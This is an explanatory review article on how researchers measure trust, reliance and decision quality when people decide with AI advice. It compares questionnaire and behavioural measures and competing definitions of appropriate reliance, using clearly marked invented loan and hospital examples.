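# Trust, appropriate reliance and decision quality when people decide with AI advice

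## What is measured when people decide with AI advice

In an AI-advised decision, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. Banks use such advice to decide on loans, employers to assess applicants, and doctors to make diagnoses, while some judges consult a computed risk score when deciding on bail. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that more than 55% of human resource leaders in the United States use predictive algorithms in hiring. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which compares ways to combine human and machine judgment, calls this the dominant arrangement wherever human experts work with predictive AI. The usual argument for leaving the final choice to a person is that the person will catch the system's mistakes.

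Researchers studying how well people decide with AI advice can measure trust, reliance and decision quality. Trust is an attitude, a person's expectation that the system will help them in a situation where it could fail them. Reliance is behaviour, whether the person follows or overrides the system's advice. Decision quality is how good the final decisions are by a stated standard, such as accuracy or payoff. Researchers can easily measure one of these and draw wrong conclusions about another, as even a single ordinary decision can show.

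### A loan refusal and its records

In this invented case, a loan officer at a regional bank opens an application from a self-employed caterer who wants 15,000 euros for a delivery van. The bank's AI system has already estimated an 18% chance of default, above the bank's limit of 12%, and its recommendation to refuse appears at the top of the screen. The officer reads the accounts and sees that last year was bad, but thinks the order book looks healthy. The officer hesitates, then refuses the loan. The review takes six minutes.

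Three weeks later, the bank surveys its staff about the system. The officer gives 6 out of 7 to the statement "I can count on its recommendations". This rating measures trust in the system as a whole, across hundreds of files, not trust in its advice about the caterer. The officer might well have given the same rating on a day that began with overriding the system three times.

The usage log's entry for the caterer records when the case was opened, the recommendation to refuse, and the final decision to refuse. A manager can use such entries to calculate how often staff decisions match the recommendations, but not how often the recommendations changed those decisions. The log doesn't record what the officer thought beforehand, so the officer may have been leaning towards approval until seeing the recommendation, or may have been going to refuse anyway.

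Six months later, an auditor pulls a sample of refusals. The bank never lent the money, so there is no repayment history to check, and the auditor asks a senior underwriter to reassess the file from the original documents. The underwriter finds that the bad year came from a one-off purchase of kitchen equipment, which the system had treated as a trading loss. The underwriter also finds that the caterer met the bank's lending criteria, so the refusal was a mistake by that standard.

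All of these records are accurate. The survey shows a satisfied user, the log shows a match, and the bank turned away a customer it wanted. If the underwriter had instead found that the caterer had large undeclared debts, the refusal would have been a good decision, but the survey answer and the log line would have been the same.

### Advice at once, or after a first answer

An experimenter can get the information missing from the bank's log by asking people what they think before they see the advice. Whether to ask this is the main choice in designing a study of AI-advised decisions, and the two standard procedures differ in whether they include the question.

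In the concurrent procedure, the person sees the case and the recommendation together and gives one answer, as the loan officer did. In the sequential procedure, the person answers unaided, sees the recommendation, and then gives a final answer. Psychologists call this second procedure the judge-advisor system. Here the person is the judge and the AI is the advisor.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a typical experiment of the sequential kind. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with a written explanation, and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted, as a check that they had read it. Finally, they predicted and rated their confidence again. If a participant's first answer already matched the AI's, the final choice offers little evidence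 of reliance. If the two differed, the researcher can see whether the participant switched to the AI's answer and whether switching was a good idea.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) describes another benefit of collecting a person's unaided answers. Researchers can compare the quality of the final decisions with how well the person would have done alone, how well the AI would have done alone, and how well an ideal decision-maker could have done by combining the information in both.

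The concurrent procedure provides little of this information. It measures how often people agree with the AI and how good their decisions are, but agreement is ambiguous in the same way as in the loan log. Researchers usually address this by adding a control condition in which people decide similar cases without AI. Comparing the two conditions gives the average effect of the advice but does not show which decisions the advice changed.

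Researchers use the concurrent procedure mostly because it resembles real work. Schoeffer and colleagues choose it because many real decisions include no independent human judgment before the AI's advice appears. They add that people who have committed to a first answer may anchor on it, and so change it less than they otherwise would have.

Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's advice can change the behaviour under study. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) describes earlier work in which requiring a first answer reduced over-reliance, where people follow advice they should have overridden. The paper adds that the requirement may also reduce appropriate reliance, since experts who have already spent time and effort on a case may pay less attention to the recommendation. *Who Goes First?* (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists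 at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, and others saw them only after entering a provisional diagnosis. The paper suggests that AI findings may help most when they disrupt the work least. Nineteen radiologists are too few to settle the matter for other professions.

Most participants in this field are not experts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that used objective metrics to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately. Twenty of the studies used a sequential procedure and four a concurrent one (some used both). Twenty drew on novices, and only two on people with expertise in the domain or in using AI. The review's selection criteria probably explain part of the lean towards sequential designs, because such metrics are much easier to compute when a study records people's decisions both before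 and after they see the advice. Still, the best measurements of reliance come largely from novices following a procedure that the loan officer never goes through.

### Misuse, disuse and the aim of design

Researchers began separating people's attitudes to a machine from their use of it before present-day AI, in studies of automation in cockpits, ships and factories. Engineers there had found that a capable machine and a competent operator could perform poorly together.

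Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), distinguished between use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use means that the operator voluntarily turns the automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, as when the operator stops monitoring the automation properly or lets it bias a decision. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation that could have helped. Abuse means that designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator is left with whatever tasks were not automated.

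They explain that disuse commonly comes from false alarms, which often occur because designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault occurs in one operating hour out of 1,000, and that an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of normal hours. Over 1,000 hours the crew hears about eleven alarms, ten of them false. After a year of this, the crew will have learned to ignore the alarm, which is quite sensible even though 99% specificity looks excellent on a data sheet.

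Abuse matters because it moves some of the responsibility away from the person at the screen. Parasuraman and Riley hold that it can promote both misuse and disuse. If managers at the invented bank allow six minutes a file and demand a written justification for every override but none for following the recommendation, officers will follow a good deal of bad advice, however they feel about the system.

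Seven years later, *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) examined the role of trust in misuse and disuse. It opens with cases of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take manual control as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

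Lee and See argue that trust should match what the automation can do, an idea known as calibrated trust. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities can lead to misuse, as in the accidents, and trust that falls short of them can lead to disuse, as in the paper mills. Their first recommendation to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust", and the others follow from it. Designers should show operators the system's past performance and how that performance depends on the situation, reveal intermediate results in a form people can understand, train operators on how reliable the system is likely to be, and be careful about giving it a human-like voice or manner. Lee and See even allow that a simpler and less capable system could sometimes be the better choice, if people understand it well enough to know when to rely on it.

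An autopilot is on or off for a stretch of time, while a loan officer using AI advice gets a new recommendation with every file. Researchers on AI advice have therefore adjusted the vocabulary to describe reliance case by case. They speak of over-reliance and under-reliance, and they call reliance appropriate when a person follows good advice and overrides the rest, though they dispute the exact standard.

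Both errors are still common. *Beyond AI advice* compared the usual arrangement with one in which a person and an AI system first decide independently, and a human tiebreaker who is not exposed to the AI's influence settles their disagreements. The tiebreakers often sided with the AI when it was right, whereas people who received the same sort of correct advice directly, and disagreed with it, did not adopt it often enough. *Beyond AI advice* says the usual arrangement is weaker because people are too poor at telling right advice from wrong and, on the whole, rely on AI too little. The finding that people rely on AI too little suggests that credulity is not the only danger, and it gives some encouragement to organisations that want their staff to rely on AI more.

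### From trust to better decisions: a chain of three links

An organisation that sets out to raise its staff's trust in an AI system, and expects better decisions as a result, is assuming a chain:

1. The programme raises trust.
2. Trust raises reliance.
3. Reliance improves decisions.

The idea that trust leads to use, and use to better decisions, is attractive because each step is plausible and because a good system improves nothing if nobody uses it. It is also convenient, since researchers can measure trust and use within weeks through surveys and usage logs, while auditing decisions is slow and costs money.

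Research gives some support to the chain from trust to reliance to better decisions. Lee and See observe that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not, and Raees and Papangelis call trust fundamental to people's willingness to adopt automated systems. If a system is much more accurate than the people it advises, relying on it more will often improve their decisions.

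But the qualifiers "tend to" and "often" matter here. Lee and See say that trust guides reliance without completely determining it. Schoeffer and colleagues go further, calling trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance where time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affect the decision. They also object that research papers conflate reliance with decision quality, and that some label reliance a "behavioral trust measure", which makes the second link true by definition and so untestable.

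Even when links 2 and 3 both hold on average, trust and decision quality can be negatively correlated. Suppose, with invented figures, that across a bank's loan officers trust correlates with reliance at 0.5, and reliance correlates with decision quality at 0.5. The correlation between trust and decision quality must then lie within √((1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.5²)) = 0.75 of the product of the other two, which is 0.25, so it could be anything from −0.5 to 1. It could be negative if, for example, the officers who trust the system most also check the documents least. The bank could not tell whether it was negative from the survey and the log, however many officers they covered.

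## Trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour

Researchers have to measure trust and reliance separately to find out how closely the two are related, but those studying AI advice have often failed to do so. Some use the word "trust" for a questionnaire score, and others use it for the share of recommendations that people accept. The older definitions of trust distinguish it from reliance more carefully.

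### Definitions of trust

The definition of trust that Lee and See called the most widely used comes from the study of organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something important to the first party, whether or not the first party can monitor or control the other. They emphasise "willingness", which is distinct from actually taking a risk.

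Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee who cooperates with a coworker, and seems to trust them, only because a powerful manager would punish the coworker for any harm. The employee takes little risk, so the cooperation is not evidence of trust. Mayer and colleagues also separate trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, and that makes staff less willing to bring it.

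Mayer and colleagues were writing about trust between two people, but Lee and See wanted a definition that would also fit machines. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a piece of automation, will help someone in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They called it an attitude because of a framework by the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, the loan officer believes that the bank's system has usually been right, feels that it will help, intends to follow its advice, and clicks "refuse". Something can interfere at every step. Lee and See point out that operators may trust the automation and intend to use it, but still not have time to switch it on.

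Both definitions place trust before the act, but at slightly different points, because Mayer and colleagues define it as a willingness, which is closer to an intention.

Philosophers largely agree that reliance means acting on the supposition that something will happen or that someone will do something. In this sense, people rely on the tide and on microwave doors. Philosophers usually define trust as reliance plus an extra factor, but they disagree about what that factor is. Ferrario (2026) reviews the proposals in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. Annette Baier proposed in 1986 that the factor is goodwill. On her account, a person who trusts accepts that the other could bear them ill will, but doesn't expect it. Others have proposed a moral obligation on the trusted party, or a belief that the two parties' interests coincide. Each proposal has counterexamples.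 For example, a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

If the extra factor that separates trust from reliance is goodwill or obligation, nobody can trust an AI system, because it has neither. Several philosophers draw this conclusion and say that people can only rely on AI. According to *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022), *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and colleagues, 2021) takes a position in between, that "trust" is the appropriate word where people attribute intent to the system and "reliance" is the better word where they don't. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) suggests instead that people who say they trust a technology may be relying on the technology and trusting its supplier.

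Ferrario wants to stop looking for an extra factor that turns reliance into trust. He treats trust as a quantity present in every instance of reliance, and it is larger when a person spends little effort on checking or is very confident of a good result. His example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to read X-rays for signs of COVID-19. Bob follows the system when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong, just as his colleagues do. But Bob also rereads the documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions, and has a data engineer build him an interface for inspecting the model. His reliance on the system is as good as theirs, but he trusts it less because he puts more effort into checking it.

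*Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on medical AI, rejects an earlier version of this account by Ferrario and two co-authors, arguing that they never justify redefining the difference between trust and reliance in terms of monitoring. The objection matters to anyone who wants to measure trust by how much people check, since people also stop checking when they are tired.

Researchers who run experiments mostly follow Lee and See, and can do so without deciding whether "trust" is the right word for an attitude towards a machine. A questionnaire can record how much a loan officer expects the system to help, whatever that expectation is called.

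### Trustworthiness and calibrated trust

Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of whoever or whatever they trust. Colquitt and Rodell, in *Justice, Trust, and Trustworthiness*, take from Mayer and colleagues the standard list of what makes a person trustworthy: ability, benevolence and integrity. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, adapt the list for AI as people's perceptions of its competence, its fit with the user's goals or ethical standards, and its legitimacy or institutional backing. These perceptions can be wrong. For example, a bank can make its system look more legitimate by putting a university's crest on the login page, without making the system any more trustworthy.

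*Who to Trust, How and Why* uses "warranted trust" as another name for calibrated trust, but the term could also be read more strictly. Suppose an officer trusts an accurate system because of the crest. The officer's trust matches the system's performance only by luck, since it would have been just as high if the system had been useless. Ferrario calls reliance calibrated only if the properties that make the system trustworthy cause the reliance. The review *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) likewise says that trust should be "grounded in" the trustworthiness of the AI.

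Lee and See describe two other ways trust can fit a system badly. When resolution is poor, large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. When specificity is poor, a person trusts the whole system equally, although some of its functions work much better than others. Suppose a lending system is right about 95% of salaried applicants and 65% of self-employed ones. If four in five applicants are salaried, it is right 89% of the time overall. A loan officer who expects it to be right 89% of the time for every applicant has perfectly calibrated trust in the system as a whole, but trusts it too little on salaried applicants and far too much on self-employed ones.

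Calibration is also hard to check, because trust and accuracy have no common scale. Nobody knows what percentage of accuracy a trust rating of 6 out of 7 corresponds to. Researchers can compare systems, since people with calibrated trust should rate a more accurate system higher than a less accurate one. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Trust is the Same* that this comparison isn't available for a single system whose performance never changes. They add that researchers then commonly look at behaviour instead, counting how often people follow right and wrong advice.

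### Questionnaires

Psychologists call an attitude a construct, meaning something they cannot observe and have to infer. To infer trust, they usually ask people to rate a series of statements and then average the ratings. One standard scale, published by Jian and colleagues in 2000, has 12 statements. Others are the Human-Computer Trust questionnaire, the Trust in Automation questionnaire and the Trust Scale for explainable AI.

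Many researchers instead use a single statement of their own, as the invented bank did. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of how researchers evaluate trust in AI and its explanations, notes that this is efficient, but that single items are usually less reliable than longer scales and reduce a complicated attitude to agreement or disagreement with one statement. It adds that researchers can't compare results between studies without standard measures. Researchers usually alter even the standard scales. Spillner and colleagues cut several items from the Human-Computer Trust questionnaire because they didn't apply to a short online task. This was sensible, but it means their average isn't directly comparable with one from the full version.

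### Measures of reliance

Behaviour is visible, so it should be simpler to measure. The most obvious measure is the agreement fraction, the share of all cases in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. A researcher can compute it from any usage log that records both answers, but it is ambiguous in the same way as the bank's log.

The switch fraction deals with this by leaving out every case in which the person's first answer already matched the AI's. It is the share of the remaining cases in which the person changed their mind after seeing the advice. Here are two invented loan officers who have each decided 100 files by giving a first answer, seeing the AI's recommendation and then deciding:

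| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| First answer matched the AI's | 90 files | 50 files |
| First answer differed | 10 files | 50 files |
| Switched to the AI's answer | 1 file | 30 files |
| Agreement fraction | 91% | 80% |
| Switch fraction | 10% | 60% |

By agreement, A relies on the system more than B does. In fact the system changed one of A's decisions and 30 of B's. A simply thinks like the system. As long as people don't abandon an answer that the AI shares, the two measures fit together like this:

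agreement fraction = match rate + (1 − match rate) × switch fraction

where the match rate is the share of cases in which the first answer was already the AI's. For officer B, that is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. A high agreement fraction can therefore come from a high match rate, from a high switch fraction, or from some of each.

The switch fraction also has weaknesses. It requires an answer given before seeing the advice, which most workplaces never collect. For someone like A, it is based on only ten files, so one more switch would double it. People who look at a difficult case twice also sometimes change their minds without advice, so a few of B's 30 switches might have happened anyway. To estimate how many, an experimenter needs a control group that answers twice without the AI.

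Where the answer is a number, researchers use the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the loan officer values the caterer's van at 10,000 euros, the AI's estimate is 14,000, and the officer settles on 13,000. The weight of advice is 3,000 / 4,000 = 0.75. A value of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means the officer adopted it completely. The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. An officer who starts at 13,900, sees 14,000 and ends at 14,200 gets a score of 3. Averages can also hide differences between people, since a mean of 0.5 could come from ten who all moved halfway or from five who adopted the advice and five who ignored it.

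The reliance level, a closely related measure, is the share of initial disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer. In a yes-or-no task it equals the switch fraction. With three or more options the two can differ, because the person may switch to an answer that the AI didn't recommend.

None of these formulas includes the correct answer. If the van is really worth 9,000 euros, giving the advice a weight of 0.75 is an expensive mistake, but the measured weight of advice is the same.

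### Opening, consulting and following

All these measures assume that the person has seen the advice. In working life, the person must first open the tool and request the advice. A doctor may open a diagnostic tool without requesting a prediction, or request one and then decide against it. Opening a tool, consulting it and following its advice are separate acts, and each can be common while the next is rare.

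When reliance starts depends partly on how it is defined. For Ferrario, it begins when a user decides to consult the system and ends when the user decides whether to follow its prediction. Most experimenters define reliance more narrowly, so a user who consults the system daily but overrides it every time has a reliance level of zero. That user may still benefit from the system, for example by getting a reason to look again. Usage dashboards often count consultations, which should not be read as a count of decisions that the advice changed.

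With a chatbot, even the last step is hard to identify, because the answer may contain no recommendation to follow or override. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, which compared a conversational assistant built on a large language model with an ordinary dashboard of charts and tables. They assigned 134 industrial decision-makers to one or the other for three manufacturing tasks of increasing complexity. People using the assistant reported less mental workload and finished the easier tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as the tasks got harder. Neither tool led to consistently more accurate decisions.

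Participants in Figliè and colleagues' study had no discrete advice to accept, so the researchers measured "intended reliance", meaning how willing people said they were to rely on the system for later decisions. In Ajzen and Fishbein's terms, this is an intention, one step short of behaviour, as the researchers acknowledge. Participants did not prefer the assistant as the sole basis for later decisions, but this result does not measure reliance in the same sense as a switch fraction.

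Reliance on chatbots could be measured from behaviour, but the measure would have to look at individual claims rather than whole recommendations. Say a plant manager asks which production line lost the most output last week, gets an answer, and sends the maintenance crew there. The chatbot recommended nothing, but the manager acted on the supposition that its answer was right, which is reliance in the philosophers' plain sense. An experimenter could plant a wrong figure in some of the answers and see how often the crew goes to the wrong line. That would show which claims people act on without checking, although the experimenter would have to choose in advance which claims to watch.

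### Reliance without trust, and trust without reliance

Schoeffer and colleagues claim that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. This is easiest to judge from cases, and the two below are invented.

People can rely on a tool they distrust. Suppose a nurse on a night shift uses a tool that ranks her eleven patients by their risk of sepsis. She has seen it raise false alarms after routine surgery and would rate its trustworthiness 2 out of 7. She is about to check bed 4 when the tool ranks bed 9 first. Two call bells are ringing, and hospital rules require a written explanation for departing from the ranking, so she goes to bed 9. This is reliance by even the strictest of the measures above, because she switched from her own first answer to the tool's. Her position is much like that of the employee described by Mayer and colleagues, who cooperated with a colleague because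 of the manager's power and not out of trust.

The other case is a dermatologist who helped test a program that classifies skin lesions. She knows how accurate it is, recommends it to family doctors and would give it 7 out of 7. When a patient comes in with a kind of lesion she has seen many times, she doesn't open the program. If the clinic's screen showed the program's answer without her asking and it matched hers, that would only be agreement. If it didn't match, she might well override it because she has felt the lesion and the program has only a photograph. Lee and See describe a similar pattern among operators, who leave automation off when the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit.

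Ferrario would dispute the example of the nurse, because he holds that all reliance involves some trust. But he allows that the amount can be very small, and *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* describes "reliance without trust" as reliance with minimal or zero trust. Much of this disagreement is about whether to call a very low level of trust "none". Under either description, the nurse followed the tool despite her low opinion of it, and a hospital would be wrong to infer a high opinion from her behaviour.

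The two cases show that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, but they don't show that trust is unimportant. The same is true of smoking and lung cancer, yet smoking greatly raises the risk. Data are needed to establish how well trust predicts reliance in practice.

### How far the two measures diverge

The call to measure trust and reliance separately predates the chatbots. Scharowski and colleagues made it in a 2022 position paper, which included no new experiment, to explain why studies disagreed about whether more transparent AI increases trust. They compare two studies from 2019. Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and found that showing examples and highlighting the words behind the AI's prediction increased trust. Cheng and colleagues showed people the inner workings of an algorithm for university admissions and found no effect on trust. The findings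 look contradictory only because both teams called what they measured trust, although Lai and Tan measured how often people followed the AI's predictions and Cheng and colleagues used a survey scale.

Scharowski and colleagues also cite a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. The 2023 survey of trust evaluation found further mismatches between self-reported trust and behaviour in several studies. Until recently, though, few researchers had measured how strongly the two are related.

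Spillner and colleagues did so in a study published in March 2026. They recruited 300 people online and asked them to imagine working in a university's student support office. Each participant saw the records of 15 second-year students, including grades, exams passed, family background and debts, and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI system offered a prediction for every student. The researchers set it to be wrong about four of the 15, so that its accuracy of 73% was close to the 70% that people had reached in a pilot.

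Half the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, and the other half gave a first answer before seeing it. Within each half, some also saw an explanation highlighting the three facts that best fitted the prediction. Participants learned how well they had done only after filling in the trust questionnaire. The analysis covers 298 people.

Average trust was 3.22 on a five-point scale. People's final answers agreed with the AI's 73% of the time, and when their first answer differed from the AI's, they switched in 35% of cases. The formula above then gives a match rate of about 59%. This estimate is rough because the agreement figure covers both halves of the sample and the switch figure only one. If it is close, people would have given about four in five of the agreeing answers anyway.

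Reported trust correlated at 0.25 with both the agreement fraction (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.35) and the switch fraction (0.09 to 0.39). A correlation of 0.25 means that two measures share about 6% of their variation (0.25 squared). The agreement and switch fractions correlated with each other at 0.70. Researchers often want a correlation above 0.70, or at least 0.50, before they treat two instruments as measuring the same thing, and the trust questionnaire's correlations with both fractions were well below either threshold.

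Trust and reliance also varied with different factors. People who felt they knew little about the subject reported lower trust in the AI, but relied on it no less. Explanations were associated with higher trust among people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction (3.34 with an explanation, 3.20 without) and lower trust among people who saw the prediction immediately (3.09 with, 3.25 without). They had no stable effect on how often people agreed with the AI. Answering first had no overall effect on trust, but people who did so accepted more of the AI's wrong predictions. This goes against the earlier finding that answering first reduces over-reliance, and Spillner and colleagues call it surprising.

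The correlation of 0.25 may well understate the connection. If the estimated match rate is right, each participant in the two-step group had only about six disagreements from which to calculate a switch fraction, and the resulting noise pulls the correlation towards zero. To illustrate with invented figures, if the switch fraction had a reliability of 0.5 and the questionnaire 0.9, the correlation without noise would be 0.25 / √(0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.37. Everyone also used the same AI, with the same accuracy, so the study could not detect trust and reliance falling together, as they might with a plainly worse system. The stakes were also imaginary. Even so, it would take a great deal of noise to reduce a true correlation of 0.7 to 0.25. The finding that trust and reliance are related but far from interchangeable fits what Lee and See argued two decades earlier.

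After an AI makes mistakes, people also seem readier to say they trust it less than to stop following its advice. Fike and colleagues reviewed six studies of AI advice under risk and found that few measured behaviour after an error. In the one study that introduced errors deliberately, by Klingbeil and colleagues in 2024, people's trust ratings fell by more than their reliance did.

### Behaviour as a measure of trust

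Findings like these could also be a reason to give up on questionnaires, since people can tick "strongly agree" without risking anything. If someone reports great trust in a system but overrides it whenever it matters, one might think their answer was poor evidence of trust. Some definitions that Lee and See review do treat trust as a behaviour, or as the state of being at risk that a behaviour brings about. Economists have people play games in which trusting someone means handing over money. Raees and Papangelis report that studies commonly measure "demonstrated" trust alongside "perceived" trust, and warn that perceived trust can be inaccurate because users may misjudge how trustworthy a system is.

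That last point is a criticism of people's judgement more than of the questionnaire. If an officer wrongly thinks the system is excellent and gives it 7 out of 7, the questionnaire has measured the officer's trust correctly. That trust is badly calibrated, and a bank would want to know about it.

The argument that people can easily say they trust advice without acting on it is stronger, and for some purposes it is right. Researchers who want to know whether advice changes decisions need to record what people do, because an attitude scale can't show this. But what people do doesn't necessarily measure their trust. Lee and See argue that behaviour also depends on workload, on how well operators understand the situation, and on confidence in their own ability. A researcher who defines trust as behaviour therefore mixes the effects of all these together, and would classify the dermatologist as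 distrustful because she is good at her job.

Confusing trust with reliance causes practical problems when conditions change. Suppose the hospital hires a second night nurse and drops the rule about written explanations. The first nurse now has time to act on her own judgement, and follows the sepsis tool half as often. A manager who infers trust from the log will conclude that her trust collapsed in a week, and may pay for a campaign to restore it, even though her opinion of the tool is still 2 out of 7.

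## When reliance counts as appropriate

In the invented loan case, the officer refused the caterer, as the AI system had recommended, and the refusal turned out to be a mistake. The officer may have been about to refuse anyway, and the system may usually be right about applicants with accounts like the caterer's. Researchers disagree about whether either possibility, if true, should affect the judgment of whether the officer relied on the system too much.

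Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance in the 22 studies they reviewed. Ten studies took what they call the traditional view, ten took the appropriateness view, and two took the dominance view.

### Eight cases, three sets of labels

When a question has a right answer, the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible cases. The table shows the labels that Raees and Papangelis list for them, with invented counts for a loan officer who has decided 100 files.

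| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Files | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 12 | Over-reliance | No label | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 9 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
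| Wrong | Right | Right | 13 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 5 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | No label | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 58 | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial reliance |

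On the traditional view, people should follow right advice and override wrong advice, whatever they thought at first. The four cases that count as appropriate are therefore the four in which the final answer is right, and the officer's rate of appropriate reliance, 76%, is the same as the officer's accuracy. The labels add information only about the 24 mistakes: the officer followed wrong advice in 15 and went against right advice in nine.

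The traditional labels don't show whether the advice changed the person's answer. In 12 of those 15 cases of over-reliance, the officer had already given the same wrong answer unaided. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) introduced the appropriateness view in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* to address this problem. They define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. They label only the cases in which either the person or the AI, but not both, was right at first, because the person's choice between the two answers matters only in those cases.

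Cabitza and colleagues proposed the dominance view in the same year, drawing on a theory about how technology comes to dominate its users' judgement. They asked how much AI changes decisions and whether it makes them better or worse. In their labels, "beneficial" or "detrimental" describes the final answer, and the rest of the label describes what the person did with the advice.

The fourth row shows how far the vocabularies diverge. Suppose the officer means to approve a loan, the system recommends refusal because of undeclared debts, and the officer checks and rightly refuses. A researcher who holds the traditional view would call this appropriate reliance, Schemmer and colleagues would call it correct AI reliance, and Cabitza and colleagues would call it beneficial over-reliance. In the dominance vocabulary, "over-reliance" means only that the person switched from their own answer to the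 AI's. A reader who took the word in its ordinary sense would think the officer had made an error, even though the advice led to the right decision.

Over-reliance rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. The formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review divides the number of cases in which a person abandoned a right answer for wrong advice by the number of initial disagreements. The invented officer did this in three of 30 disagreements, so the rate is 10%. By the traditional labels in the table, the rate is 75%, because the officer followed 15 of the 20 wrong recommendations.

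### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues measure appropriate reliance with two fractions. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

RAIR = switches from a wrong first answer to right advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

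RSR = right first answers kept against wrong advice / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

For the invented officer, RAIR is 13 / (13 + 9), or 59%, and RSR is 5 / (5 + 3), or 63%. Higher is better for both. Only a person who can tell good advice from bad can score highly on both, because someone who always follows the AI has an RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who never changes their mind has the reverse.

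Reporting the fractions separately can show effects that would not be visible in a single score. Schemmer and colleagues tested explanations of AI advice in an experiment with 200 participants. According to Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, the explanations raised RAIR but made no significant difference to RSR, meaning that they helped people accept right advice but showed no sign of helping them resist wrong advice.

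A combined score can make reliance look more appropriate than separate measures do. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding plain-language explanations raised a score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the researchers warn against treating the gain as evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong. If an AI is right more often than not, anything that makes people follow its advice more often will tend to raise such a score.

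Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) develop the dominance view further in *Under what influence*. They object that RAIR and RSR each use only a small part of the data. This makes the fractions imprecise and, they think, harder to interpret than standard statistics. The invented officer's RSR comes from eight files out of 100, so resisting the AI's advice in one more of them would have raised it from 63% to 75%. Campagner and colleagues also point out that Schemmer and colleagues set the ideal at 100% on both fractions, which gives no way to rank two people who fall short of it in different ways.

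They prefer odds ratios, a standard statistic in medical research. Their ratio for automation bias compares how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they kept it:

automation bias = a / (N − a) × (N − b) / b

Here a is the number of right answers given up, b is the number kept, and N is the total number of cases. For the invented officer, the ratio is 3/97 × 95/5, or 0.59. A value above 1 would mean that the officer gave in to wrong advice more often than not. A matching ratio for self-anchoring bias compares how often people kept a wrong answer despite right advice with how often they switched. For the officer, this ratio is 0.66.

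Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four studies of medical diagnosis, with 330 practitioners and more than 15,000 decisions. In the study of MRI scans, the second ratio, for self-anchoring, was 6.94. When these practitioners were wrong and the AI was right, they were far more likely to keep their own answer than to change it. The rate of agreement between practitioners' final decisions and the AI's, which reached 81% in the four studies, could therefore overstate the AI's influence.

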